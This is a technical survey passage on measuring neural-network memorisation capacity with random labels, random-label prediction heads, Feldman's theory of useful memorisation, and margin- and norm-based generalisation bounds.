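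Networks show a milder version of the same effect, because real images share patterns. Nakkiran and colleagues found that adding label noise or data augmentation increased the network size needed to fit the training set, while longer training raises the EMC. Random labels are better for comparing models' capacity, because they contain no pattern that could favor one model over another. The EMC on the real labels is more useful for predicting when a model will begin to fit its own training set.

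### Converting labels into bits

Memorisation can be compared across tasks in bits, but not by sample size alone, because 50,000 labels from ten classes are harder to memorise than 50,000 from two. A label drawn from $k$ equally likely classes carries $\log_2k$ bits, so $n$ independent labels carry $n\log_2k$. If a trained network reproduces all of them from the inputs, its weights must hold at least that much information.

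The small Inception network in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues fitted all 50,000 random CIFAR-10 labels, which contain

$$50{,}000\times\log_2 10\approx50{,}000\times3.32\approx166{,}000\text{ bits}.$$

Inception has 1,649,402 weights, so it stored at least 0.10 bits per weight. The measurements on language models below suggest that networks can store far more. At 3.6 bits per weight, a figure that may not hold for a convolutional network, it would take about 1.8 million randomly labelled images to reach Inception's capacity.

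An imperfect fit stores less than the number of correct labels suggests. To recover the full list from the network's answers, one would also need to know which answers are wrong and what the right ones are. Subtracting this cost gives, for accuracy $A$ well above chance, at least

$$n\big[\log_2k-H(A)-(1-A)\log_2(k-1)\big]\text{ bits},$$

where $H(A)=-A\log_2A-(1-A)\log_2(1-A)$.

*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) trained a two-layer Transformer to memorise a random integer from 1 to 512 for each pair of integers, so each answer carried 9 bits. The network memorised 80% of its training examples. For this result, the formula gives 6.5 bits per example, compared with 7.2 if each correct answer counts for 9 bits and nothing is subtracted for wrong ones. The paper reports storage of 2.9 bits per parameter. When only the embeddings were trained and the inner layers kept their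 random initial weights, the network memorised 5% of the examples, or 0.4 bits per trainable parameter.

### Language models trained on random strings

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to language models. They built data sets of 64-token sequences, drawing each token uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. To measure how much a trained model had memorised, they took the total number of bits in the data and subtracted the number needed to encode the data with the model's help. This calculation uses the probability the model gives to each correct token, so it also counts partial knowledge.

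The models had the GPT-2 architecture, with one to eight layers and about 100,000 to 20 million parameters. Morris and colleagues trained each for a million steps with batches of 2,048 sequences, using five random seeds for each data set size. Memorisation rose with data set size until it levelled off, and they took the highest value as the model's capacity.

The paper first appeared in May 2025, and its August 2025 revision gives a headline figure of 3.6 bits per parameter. The average was 3.51 for models trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 for those trained with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the precision raised it by only 9%. Individual 16-bit models ranged from 2.86 to 3.94, so the headline figure is good for rough planning but not for distinguishing two models of similar size.

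Morris and colleagues acknowledge that these values are lower bounds, and their training curves show how a run can fall short. One model memorised almost the same amount on most data sets, but about 45% less on the largest, which had 8 million sequences. The researchers expected longer training to close the gap, even though the model had already trained on that data set for a million steps, or about 256 passes.

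Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, estimated a capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter, about a fifth of the earlier figure. They trained two-layer Transformers with a single attention head to predict one random label for each four-token input. The two studies differ in architecture, training and task, so the cause of the difference is unclear. A figure in bits per parameter from one setting should not be used in another without a new measurement.

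Song and Ye also measured how long memorisation takes. If $f$ is the information in the random labels divided by the model's estimated capacity, the number of epochs needed to reach 99% training accuracy was about

$$12\,e^{11.1f}$$

for $f$ between 0.02 and 0.51. That is 37 epochs when the labels fill a tenth of the capacity and about 3,100 when they fill half. A sweep that stopped every run at 100 epochs would find that these models fail at about 19% of their capacity. Unless the longest runs in a sweep have levelled off, it compares how fast the models memorise rather than how much they can store.

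### Classifiers other than neural networks

The random-label test also works for decision trees, nearest-neighbour methods and other classifiers. Sandoval Segura, Lauw and colleagues tried two versions of it in *The Labeling Distribution Matrix (LDM)* (2019).

The labelling distribution matrix measures how much a classifier's predictions change when its training labels change. In one experiment, each column of the matrix came from shuffling the labels of a small data set of flowers, training the classifier, and computing the probability it gave to every possible labelling of a few held-out points. With five points and three classes, there are 243 labellings. The capacity score was the entropy of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over such columns, fitted to the matrix.

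Sandoval Segura and colleagues judged the results inconclusive. The score ranked a classifier that copies the label of the nearest neighbour far below one that averages over ten neighbours, although the single-neighbour version is much more flexible. High entropy can come from confident predictions that vary between shuffles or from vague predictions that hardly vary, and the score does not distinguish the two.

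Their other method, the label recorder, is the random-label test, scored by how many labels the classifier reproduces. On 150 flowers with three classes, the single-neighbour classifier and an unpruned decision tree both averaged 149.34. One pair of identical flowers would explain the shortfall, because the two would get different labels two-thirds of the time. The count includes lucky guesses. Naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, scored 60.79, but guessing alone would give 50.

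In *The Label Recorder Method*, Rong, Khant and colleagues developed this into a label-recording score, the average training accuracy on random labels. They ran 500 trials on 300 images of handwritten zeros and ones with shuffled labels, then repeated the test on random synthetic inputs.

| Classifier | Score on digits | Score on synthetic inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, depth 1 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
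| Decision tree, depth 6 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Decision tree, depth 16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Logistic regression | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Quadratic discriminant | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Six nearest neighbours | 0.65 | 0.66 |

Limiting the depth of a tree lowered its score, as expected. The scores also depended on the inputs, most of all for the quadratic discriminant. The support vector machine and logistic regression both draw linear boundaries, so they have the same hypothesis class and the same Rademacher complexity. The ten-point difference between their scores on the digits comes from training.

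Rong and colleagues also varied the sample size from 100 to 5,000. Most scores fell towards 50%, but the score for six nearest neighbours stayed at about 66% throughout. This classifier stores the whole training set, and each point's own label is always one of the six votes on its prediction, so increasing the sample size will never bring its score down to 50%.

One way to turn a score into a capacity is to compare the classifier with a lookup table that stores $m$ labels and guesses the rest. The table matches the classifier's accuracy on $n$ random labels when $m$ is $n$ times the multi-class correlation given earlier. This formula is correct for a lookup table but can mislead for other classifiers. Thresholds on a line have a correlation of about 0.007 on 50,000 points, which the formula converts to about 350 memorised labels. But thresholds can produce only 50,001 patterns on those points,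 so identifying one takes less than 16 bits. The best threshold does slightly better than chance across the whole sample without storing any particular label.

### Whether capacity predicts test error

Among large networks, those that can store more random labels tend to have lower test error. Nakkiran and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10 with 15% label noise. Test error peaked at roughly the width where the network could just fit the training set, then fell again as the network grew, a pattern called double descent.

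"Deep Double Descent" suggests that a network at the peak in test error has essentially one way to fit the data, so forcing it to fit a few wrong labels worsens its predictions elsewhere. In this account, a larger network has many ways to fit the same data, and gradient descent finds one that fits the wrong labels with less harm to other predictions. The paper hypothesizes that raising the effective model complexity (EMC) reduces test error when the EMC is well below or well above the number of training examples, and may increase it only when the two are close. It does not give a general rule for how close they must be.

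Capacity measured on random data can help locate the double descent peak in test loss. When Morris and colleagues trained on real text, test loss was highest as the size of the data set in bits approached the model's capacity, and it fell rapidly once the data exceeded that capacity. The peak may matter little in practice, however. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that double descent generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models and vision Transformers, possibly because of early stopping and similar measures.

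A network with more capacity does not have to learn a more complex function. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) distinguishes the complexity a network uses on training examples from the complexity it uses on new ones. On CIFAR-10, it found that bigger networks did not necessarily learn more complex functions for unseen images. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) concludes that high-capacity models seem to adapt to the data without becoming more complex than necessary. Wilson adds that larger models past the peak fit the training data about equally well but can be more compressible.

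A network with enough capacity to memorise its training set may not do so. Song and Ye trained small Transformers on division modulo a prime number, a task with an exact rule. Some models that could have memorised the whole training set learned the rule without memorising first. These models needed fewer epochs to learn the rule than to memorise random labels with the same information content. Larger models memorised faster, and above a certain size they fitted the training set first and generalised only later, a delay known as grokking. The model size at which learning the rule and memorising random labels took equally long was correlated with the size at which grokking began, though the two sizes differed by a consistent offset.

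Capacity is linked even more weakly to test accuracy when the architectures differ. The three-layer MLP tested by Zhang and colleagues has 5% more weights than Inception and also fitted every random label, but its test accuracy on true labels was 33 percentage points lower. If the two networks store similar amounts of information per weight, which the experiment did not measure, capacity explains almost none of that difference.

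Several large studies have compared other candidate predictors of generalisation. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) tested over 40 measures, some from theoretical bounds and others from experiments, on more than 10,000 trained convolutional networks. Some measures were promising, while others failed surprisingly. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) applied a stricter standard, under which a measure had to predict reliably which of two networks generalises better across many kinds of change to the training setup. By this standard, no existing measure did better than a coin flip. Most could predict the effect of more training data, but all had difficulty with changes in width and depth, which are also obvious ways to change a network's capacity.

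The main findings of these two studies do not concern random-label accuracy, so they provide no evidence that it can rank models by test error. Random-label accuracy also fits poorly into this kind of comparison. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024), which discusses a later competition to predict generalisation, defines a complexity measure as a measurement of a network's structure, such as its weights or activations. But random-label accuracy is a property of a training recipe, and measuring it for 10,000 recipes would take at least 10,000 more training runs. On a data set the size of CIFAR-10, many of those runs would probably reach an accuracy close to 1, so a useful comparison would need a full sweep of sample sizes for each recipe.

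## Measuring random-label fit during ordinary training

Repeating the random-label test at several sample sizes takes many training runs, and the networks it produces are useless for the real task. Becker and Risse proposed a test that needs less computation in *Learned Random Label Predictions as a Neural Network Complexity Metric*. Each training example gets a fixed random label in addition to its true label. The network trains on the true labels, while a small extra output layer learns to predict the random labels from the network's features. Becker, Konrad and colleagues extended the method in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* and interpreted the extra layer's accuracy as an empirical estimate of Rademacher complexity.

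### The extra output layer

An image classifier consists of a feature extractor, which turns each image into a list of numbers called features, and a final linear layer that turns the features into class scores. The extra layer, called a random-label prediction head, sits beside the final layer and receives the same features. Let $p_y$ be the probability that the network gives to the true class $y$, and $q_r$ the probability that the head gives to the image's random label $r$. The two losses are

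$$L_{\text{class}}=-\log p_y,\qquad L_{\text{random}}=-\log q_r.$$

The first loss trains the network. The second trains only the head, because its gradient stops at the features. Adding the head therefore doesn't change what the network learns.

Becker and colleagues used two main settings.

| | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Network | WideResNet-16-4 (convolutional) | ViT-B/32 (vision transformer) |
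| Epochs | 200 | 90 |
| Regularisation | none | weight decay, random flips |
| Random labels | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Images per random label | 5 | about 13 |
| Accuracy of guessing | 0.01% | 0.001% |

### What the head measured

On ImageNet the head reached about 70% random-label accuracy by the end of training, while the network's training accuracy on the true labels levelled off at about 93%. Training had not shaped the features to help with the random labels, but they differed enough between images for a linear layer to tell most of the images apart. The head's accuracy began to rise slightly before epoch 20, when training and test accuracy started to diverge.

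The head could score low early in training just because it had not trained for long. Becker and colleagues therefore saved a copy of the network after each epoch, froze the copy, and trained a new head on its features. The new heads also had low accuracy on the early checkpoints, and the head trained on the untrained network's features failed to fit the random labels.

Accuracy also rose with depth. Of the heads attached after each of the transformer's 12 layers, the first scored almost 0% and the later ones scored much higher. The first layer's output still contains a lot of detail about each image, so accuracy must also depend on whether that detail is in a form that a linear layer can use. But in RoBERTa, a language model that Becker and colleagues trained to classify questions from Yahoo! Answers, accuracy peaked at layer 7 and then declined.

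In the 2024 experiments, Becker and Risse attached heads to VGG that copied every layer after the attachment point. Accuracy was higher when the heads branched off earlier, which seems to be the opposite trend with depth. But those heads had more trainable layers of their own, so they could do more of the fitting themselves.

Dropout, weight decay, label smoothing and mixup all lowered the head's accuracy, though substantial memorisation remained even at the strongest mixup setting. To check this accuracy against a more direct measure, Becker and colleagues gave 10% of the ImageNet images wrong labels and recorded how many of these labels the network itself fitted. The two measures fell together under dropout, weight decay and label smoothing, and strong weight decay brought both close to zero.

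Wider networks scored higher, until the score levelled off at 100%. Becker and colleagues also trained whole networks of each width on the random labels. Across widths, the whole network's accuracy and the head's accuracy had a correlation of 0.93.

### Penalising the fit

The head can also serve as a regulariser. The penalty on the feature extractor is

$$-\lambda\log(1-q_r),$$

where $\lambda$ sets its strength. It is large when the head confidently predicts the correct random label. (The formula in the paper lacks the minus sign, and minimising that version would reward correct predictions.) The head still trains to predict the random labels, while the penalty changes the features to make this harder.

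The values of $\lambda$, some of which exceed $10^5$, are less extreme than they look because the gradient of the penalty with respect to the head's score for $r$ is $\lambda q_r$. Once $q_r$ has fallen to 0.0001, a $\lambda$ of 10,000 gives a gradient of 1, about the largest that the ordinary class loss can produce.

On ImageNet, the penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, to 68.5%, at $\lambda=10^4$, while training accuracy fell. With ten heads, each with its own random labels, test accuracy reached 69.2%. On CIFAR-100, the penalty reduced the head's accuracy to chance and did not affect training accuracy, but test accuracy fell even when the penalty was weak. A vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100 behaved the same way, so the difference seems to come from the data set rather than the architecture.

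Earlier results gave reason to doubt the ImageNet gain. In some of the 2024 experiments, an earlier penalty, which pushed the head towards equal probabilities for all random labels, had appeared to improve CIFAR-100 accuracy. Becker and Risse traced those gains to side effects of the penalty, which acted like a higher learning rate and like label smoothing. Most of the benefit disappeared once they tuned both.

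As a control for the newer penalty, Becker and colleagues reshuffled the random labels every epoch so that the head could not learn them. Test accuracy did not improve at any penalty strength and fell at high strengths. The gain therefore depends on labels that the head can learn. But the comparison is uneven because $q_r$ stays near 0.00001 with reshuffled labels, so at the same $\lambda$ the penalty affects the features much less than it does once the head has begun to learn.

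The penalty might also have hidden the information from one head without removing it. To test this, Becker and colleagues froze a penalised network and trained a new head on it, which reached 14.65% accuracy, compared with about 70% without the penalty. (The paper gives $\lambda$ as $10^{-4}$ here, probably a misprint for $10^4$.) However, the new head had to predict the same random labels as the old one. New labels would have been a better test, because the extractor had trained specifically against the old ones. The penalty had little effect on another measure of sample-specific information. An attack that tries to tell training images from unseen ones was right 64.3% of the time without the penalty and 62.3% with it, where guessing gives 50%.

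Some of the memorisation moved to other layers. When the penalty used only the head on layer 12, random-label accuracy also fell at layers 10 and 11 but rose at layers 2 to 6. Penalising all 12 layers suppressed memorisation throughout the network but did not improve test accuracy. Penalising layer 8 alone improved test accuracy about as much as penalising layer 12 alone, although the random labels became readable again in the layers after it. The gain in test accuracy therefore does not correspond to the total amount of memorisation in the network. Becker and colleagues suggest that penalising every layer is too harsh, since early layers may have legitimate uses for sample-specific features.

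### Rare examples and useful memorisation

Becker and colleagues propose that the penalty's effect depends on how well the training set covers the data, which would explain why it helped on ImageNet and hurt on CIFAR-100. With enough examples, suppressing memorisation makes the network rely on features that are typical of each class. But when there are too few, a class's training images may share features only by chance, and the network would do better to memorise individual images.

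This hypothesis draws on an older theory from *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019), which treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as birds of one species photographed from one angle. Many subpopulations are rare, so a training set often contains exactly one example from a subpopulation. If the subpopulation makes up about $1/n$ of the data, memorising that example's label will probably help classify new examples from it. If it is far rarer, the memorised label is useless. One example isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so the most accurate strategy is to memorise the label in both.

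Feldman gives a numerical example with 50,000 subpopulations, $n=50{,}000$ training examples and frequencies that follow Zipf's law, so the $i$-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the training examples are then the only ones from their subpopulation, and each of these that the learner fails to fit adds about $0.47/n$ to its expected error. With ten classes, a learner that guessed the labels of all these examples would get about 90% of them wrong and lose about $0.9\times0.17\times0.47\approx7$ percentage points of accuracy.

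Feldman defines how strongly a learner memorises example $i$ as

$$\Pr[h(x_i)=y_i\mid \text{trained on }S]-\Pr[h(x_i)=y_i\mid \text{trained on }S\text{ without example }i],$$

where the probabilities are over the randomness of training. The score is near 1 when the network gets an example right only if it has trained on it.

Computing the score exactly would take separate training runs for every example. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained thousands of networks on random 70% subsets and compared those trained on a given example with those that were not. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training examples scored at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random.

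They also looked for pairs in which one memorised training image strongly affected accuracy on one test image. On CIFAR-100 they found 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 test images, 774 of which appeared in only one pair. Removing the training images in these pairs lowered test accuracy by 2.5 points, almost entirely through errors on those 888 images. The strongest pairs were mostly near-duplicates, an artefact of how the data set was collected, but most of the others were only visually similar.

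*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, reports further support from text classification, but notes that memorising wrong labels can hurt when there are many and that some of the theory may not apply to typical data sets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the theory, arguing that memorised rare examples can also help a model with new combinations of their features.

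Several of the experiments by Becker and colleagues fit the undersampling explanation:

- **Smaller training sets.** On subsets of ImageNet, the penalty improved test accuracy only when the subset was large. The head's accuracy was higher on small subsets, so if memorisation were always harmful, the penalty should have helped more there. (Part of that higher accuracy is automatic, because fewer images share each random label.)
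- **Rare classes.** On a version of ImageNet with unequal class sizes, a network with the penalty did not learn classes with fewer than 80 training images. Results for larger classes were mixed.
- **Wrong labels.** The penalty improved test accuracy substantially when some of the ImageNet labels were wrong. With 10% wrong labels, it lowered accuracy on those labels while accuracy on the intact ones stayed high. The usual regularisers gave similar improvements in test accuracy.
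- **Duplicates.** The penalty did less harm on a version of CIFAR-100 without the duplicates shared by the training and test sets. Duplicates therefore explain part of the harm, but not all of it.

The explanation lacks an independent measure of undersampling. On the unequal version of ImageNet, classes failed when they had fewer than 80 training images. CIFAR-100 has 500 per class, yet the penalty still hurt. If a data set counts as undersampled whenever the penalty hurts, no result could disprove the explanation.

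Feldman's theory also fits the CIFAR-100 result only partly. Feldman shows that the average memorisation score equals the generalisation gap in expectation. The penalty left training accuracy on CIFAR-100 unchanged and lowered test accuracy, so the gap grew. In Feldman's sense, the penalised network memorised more of its true labels, even though the head could no longer predict the random ones. The network may have fitted the rare images using accidental shared features, as Becker and colleagues suggest, but it still memorised their labels.

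A comparison of individual images supports this distinction. Becker and colleagues averaged the head's accuracy on each CIFAR-100 training image over 50 runs and found a correlation of only 0.08 with Feldman and Zhang's scores. Repeated estimates of the head's accuracy on each image correlated at about 0.9 with each other, so noise does not explain the low correlation.

Feldman and Zhang's score is high when the rest of the training set does not predict an image's true label, while the head's accuracy is high when the image's features are easy to tell apart from those of other images, whatever its true label. For instance, two near-identical images of an unusual bee would have low Feldman and Zhang scores even if the network memorises both, because the network can learn the label of either one from the other.

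### Whether the score estimates Rademacher complexity

The head's accuracy can't be an estimate of the Rademacher complexity of the network's hypothesis class. Training does not change that complexity, but the accuracy on ImageNet rose from near zero to 70% during a single run.

The head is fitted over a different class, which consists of all linear layers on the features the network has learned so far. This class is not fixed in advance, because the network learned those features from the same images and their true labels.

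Feldman and Zhang showed how much the features depend on the labels. They trained a ResNet50 on all of CIFAR-100, froze its features, and trained 4,000 new final layers on random 70% subsets. Only 38 images had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network on each subset. A new final layer could predict the labels of images it had never trained on because the features already encoded those labels.

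Using the head's accuracy in the bound gives false guarantees. When the network was trained with the penalty on CIFAR-100, its training error was almost zero and the head did no better than guessing. Using the head's score as the complexity would therefore bound the true error at about 2% on the task of deciding which half of the classes an image belongs to, but the network's actual error was much higher.

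The score also depends on the size of the head. A linear head with $d$ features and $K$ random labels has $dK$ weights, plus $K$ intercepts. A WideResNet's final feature count is 64 times its width factor, or 256 at width 4 (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, *Wide Residual Networks*, 2016). The vision transformer has 768 features (*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, 2020). The random labels never influence the features during measurement, so all the information about them must be in the head's weights.

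| Head | Weights | Bits in the random labels | Bits per weight for a perfect fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10 labels | 2,560 | 166,000 | 65 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 labels, one head per class | 2,560 per head | 1,660 per head | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-100, 1,024 labels | 262,144 | 500,000 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 10,000 labels | 2.56 million | 664,000 | 0.26 |
| ImageNet, 100,000 labels | 76.8 million | 21.3 million | 0.28 |
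| ImageNet, one label per image | 984 million | 24 million | 0.02 |

With ten labels and a single head, a perfect fit on CIFAR-100 would need 65 bits per weight, which is impossible if the weights are 32-bit numbers, however good the features are. The 2024 version also used ten labels but reached nearly 100%, because it had a separate head for each of the 100 true classes, and each head had only 500 images to fit. At the settings used in 2026, the heads are almost as large as the networks they measure. The WideResNet has about 2.7 million weights, judging by its layer sizes, and the transformer has 86 million.

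The experimental results match these counts. On CIFAR-100, increasing the number of random labels first lowered the head's accuracy, because guessing became harder, and then raised it to 100% as the head grew. A head with 1,024 labels could fit only small subsets of the images. With ten labels, adding a large hidden layer to the head let it recover many more of the images' random labels.

On ImageNet, giving every image its own label, which requires a larger head, raised the accuracy above the standard head's 70%. The transformer was the same, so 70% is not its limit. Becker and colleagues suggest instead that the standard head may have stopped there because the transformer lacks the capacity to memorise the whole data set.

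The effect is clearest with two random labels. The limit of about two points per feature for a linear classifier, which *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) describes as storage capacity, allows 256 features to fit only about 512 images out of 50,000. The counting argument from the first section also limits how well the head can do on all 50,000. With an intercept, the head has 257 adjustable weights, and Cover's formula gives at most $N$ labellings with $\ln N\approx1{,}600$. The complexity is then at most

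$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times1{,}600}{50{,}000}}\approx0.25.$$

This holds for any 256 features, no matter how large the network that produced them. But a head with 10,000 labels can fit them all on the same images, and splitting those labels into two halves then gives a random-label correlation of 1. The same network's correlation can therefore be at most about 0.25 or as high as 1, depending on the head.

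The agreement with whole networks trained on random labels is also weaker evidence than the correlation of 0.93 suggests. Widening a WideResNet adds features, and each extra feature adds 10,000 weights to the head. Becker and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently large head's accuracy depends mainly on the feature extractor, but their comparison changes the size of the extractor and the head together. Projecting every network's features down to the same dimension before attaching the head would separate the two effects.

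The head's size does not distort comparisons within one network. Every layer of the vision transformer has 768 features, so the rise with depth shows a real change in how much sample-specific information a linear layer can extract. Comparisons between epochs or regularisers are also sound, as long as the number of random labels, the images and the head's training stay the same.

As with the random features described earlier, linear layers have a valid bound if their features do not depend on the sample. Suppose someone trains the extractor on one data set, freezes it, and then trains a two-class linear layer on 256 of its features using 50,000 new images. The complexity of these linear layers is at most 0.25 by the count above. With 95% confidence, the true error exceeds the training error by at most $0.25+0.018$, or about 27 percentage points. The counting argument gives this guarantee without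 training a linear layer on random labels.

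## Upper bounds from weights, margins and training paths

A generalization guarantee needs an upper bound on complexity, and training runs cannot supply one, however many are done. Theorists instead restrict the class of all functions an architecture can represent to those with small weights, or with weights near their values at the start of training, and prove a bound for that smaller class.

### Linear functions with small weights

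Consider the functions $h(x)=w\cdot x$ whose weight vector $w$ has length at most $B$, on inputs of length at most $R$. Their outputs are real-valued scores rather than $\pm1$, but the definition of Rademacher complexity still applies. For one draw of random signs, the best function maximises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,w\cdot x_i=\frac1n\,w\cdot\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_ix_i\Big).$$

The best $w$ points in the same direction as the sum in brackets and has the full length $B$. Averaging over the signs gives

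$$\widehat{\mathfrak R}_S=\frac Bn\,\mathbb E\Big\|\sum_i\sigma_ix_i\Big\|\le\frac Bn\sqrt{\mathbb E\Big\|\sum_i\sigma_ix_i\Big\|^2}=\frac Bn\sqrt{\sum_i\|x_i\|^2}\le\frac{BR}{\sqrt n}.$$

The first inequality holds because an average never exceeds the root of the average square. Expanding the square gives the terms $\sigma_i\sigma_j\,x_i\cdot x_j$, which average to zero unless $i=j$. The sum is a random walk of $n$ steps that ends about $R\sqrt n$ from its start.

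With $B=10$, $R=1$ and 50,000 examples, the upper bound is 0.045, regardless of the number of weights.

### How a margin turns this into an error bound

Small weights alone do not limit classification error, since shrinking $w$ leaves every prediction unchanged. The size of the weights must therefore be measured relative to the margin, which for a single score is $y\,w\cdot x$ and is positive when the prediction is correct.

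Choose a threshold $\gamma>0$ and replace the error with the ramp loss, which is 1 when the margin is negative, 0 when it exceeds $\gamma$, and a straight line in between. The ramp loss is never smaller than the error, and its slope is at most $1/\gamma$. By a standard result called the contraction lemma, applying such a function to the scores multiplies their complexity by at most $1/\gamma$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $w$ of length at most $B$ then satisfies

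$$\mathrm{err}(h)\le\big(\text{share of training margins below }\gamma\big)+\frac{2BR}{\gamma\sqrt n}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The 2 appears because the random signs now multiply losses instead of predictions.

This bound can be useful even when the unrestricted class fits every labelling. Suppose each input has length 1 and only two non-zero coordinates. The first coordinate is 0.1 times the true label. The other is a spike of height 0.995, in a position chosen at random from so many that no two training inputs share it. A linear classifier can fit any labels by giving each spike its own weight, so the class of all linear classifiers has complexity 1 on these inputs.

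| Labels on 50,000 inputs | Weights that give every point a margin of 1 | Length of $w$ | Guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 10 on the first coordinate, 0 elsewhere | 10 | at most 11% |
| Random | about ±1 on each of 50,000 spikes | about 225 | at most 203% (vacuous) |

The random labels are just as easy to fit perfectly, but fitting them with the same margin requires weights with a norm more than 20 times as large.

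The theorem requires $B$ to be fixed in advance, but we learn the length of $w$ only after training. The usual remedy is to prove the bound for $B=1,2,4,8,\dots$ at once, giving the $k$-th class a failure probability of $\delta/(k(k+1))$ so that the total is at most $\delta$. A weight vector of length 10 then falls in the class with $B=16$, which raises the guarantee from 11% to 17%, though a finer grid would make this increase smaller.

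### The spectral-norm bound for deep networks

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved a deep-network counterpart, in which a quantity called spectral complexity takes the place of $B$. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. For a ReLU network with $L$ layers, let $s_i$ be the spectral norm of layer $i$'s weight matrix and $b_i$ the distance of that matrix from a reference matrix. The spectral complexity is

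$$R_A=s_1s_2\cdots s_L\,\Big(\sum_i(b_i/s_i)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}.$$

The product limits how far the output can move when the input moves a distance of 1. We choose each reference matrix before training, for example zero, or the identity for a residual network. We find $b_i$ by measuring how far each unit's incoming weights are from their reference values and adding up these distances.

If the inputs have length at most $R$ and the widest layer has $W$ units, the true error is at most the share of training margins below $\gamma$ plus a term of order

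$$\frac{R\,R_A\ln W}{\gamma\sqrt n},$$

apart from constants, logarithms and the usual confidence term. The result holds for every margin and every setting of the weights at once, so nobody has to guess the norms beforehand.

The proof replaces each weight matrix with the nearest member of a finite list. A small replacement error in one layer is multiplied by at most the product of the spectral norms of the later layers, which is why the bound contains a product of spectral norms. The number of approximate networks is at most the lengths of the lists multiplied together, and a refined version of the earlier counting argument converts this count into an upper bound on Rademacher complexity.

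The margin must be divided by the spectral complexity $R_A$ because, as Nagarajan explains, a bound that depended on the raw margin alone would be invalid. Doubling the last layer's weights doubles every margin without changing any prediction, so repeated doubling would make such a bound arbitrarily small. When the reference matrices are zero, doubling these weights also doubles $R_A$, so the ratio of the margin to $R_A$ stays the same.

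Bartlett and colleagues tested the measure on a version of AlexNet without regularisation. On CIFAR-10, the raw margins looked similar for true and random labels. After normalisation, the margins for random labels were clearly smaller, as they should be. The product of spectral norms kept growing after the generalisation gap had levelled off, but dividing it by the margins removed the growth.

Normalised margins on CIFAR-100 with its true labels were about as small as those on CIFAR-10 with random labels. Bartlett and colleagues consider this consistent with the high test error on CIFAR-100. But a network can learn something from CIFAR-100's true labels and nothing from random ones, so normalised margins did not reflect a real difference between the two cases.

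### Whether the norm bounds fall below 1

Bartlett and colleagues compared distributions of margins and did not report a value for the bound. In *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks*, Neyshabur, Li and colleagues calculated several norm-based bounds, with all their constants, for two-layer networks with up to 32,768 hidden units. They expressed each bound as a capacity $C$, where the bound on the gap is about $\sqrt{C/n}$ and $n$ is the number of training examples. A bound is therefore useful only if $C$ is well below $n$. Every capacity was far above $n$, so all the bounds were vacuous.

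Most of the bounds also changed in the wrong direction as the networks grew wider. Test error kept falling, while the earlier norm-based bounds fell at first and then rose. Neyshabur and colleagues traced much of the rise to the random initial weights, whose total size grows with width even though training moves each unit less. They proved a new bound that depends on how far each unit's incoming weights move from their initial values and how large its outgoing weights are. Only this bound decreased with width. It also gave smaller normalised margins for random labels than for true ones, but it was still vacuous.

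A sharper proof for the same class would not solve the problem. For two-layer networks with spectral norms at most $s_1$ and $s_2$ and $h$ hidden units, Neyshabur and colleagues proved that on some inputs the complexity is at least a constant times

$$s_1s_2R\sqrt{h/n}.$$

Networks with small spectral norms can match random signs this well. Any tighter bound has to use a smaller class of networks or more information about the data.

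### A measure computed from the data alone

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, studied very wide two-layer ReLU networks in which gradient descent changes only the first layer. In such a network, the weights barely move from their random starting point, and the network behaves almost like a linear function of a fixed set of features. A kernel, which gives the inner product of two inputs' features, then describes the whole training process. For inputs of length 1, its values form the matrix

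$$H_{ij}=\frac{x_i\cdot x_j\,\big(\pi-\arccos(x_i\cdot x_j)\big)}{2\pi}.$$

If $y$ is the list of training labels, the test error of the trained network is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,y^\top H^{-1}y}{n}}$$

plus a term that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$. The link with the linear case is direct. The total distance the weights travel is at most about $B=\sqrt{y^\top H^{-1}y}$, each input's feature vector has length $R=1/\sqrt2$, and $2BR/\sqrt n$ is the formula above.

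The measure depends on the labels through $y^\top H^{-1}y=\sum_i(v_i\cdot y)^2/\lambda_i$, where $v_i$ and $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of $H$. It is small when the labels lie mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. In experiments with two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images, the true labels lined up with these eigenvectors, while random labels spread almost evenly over all of them. Gradient descent fits directions with large eigenvalues first, so random labels also take longer to fit.

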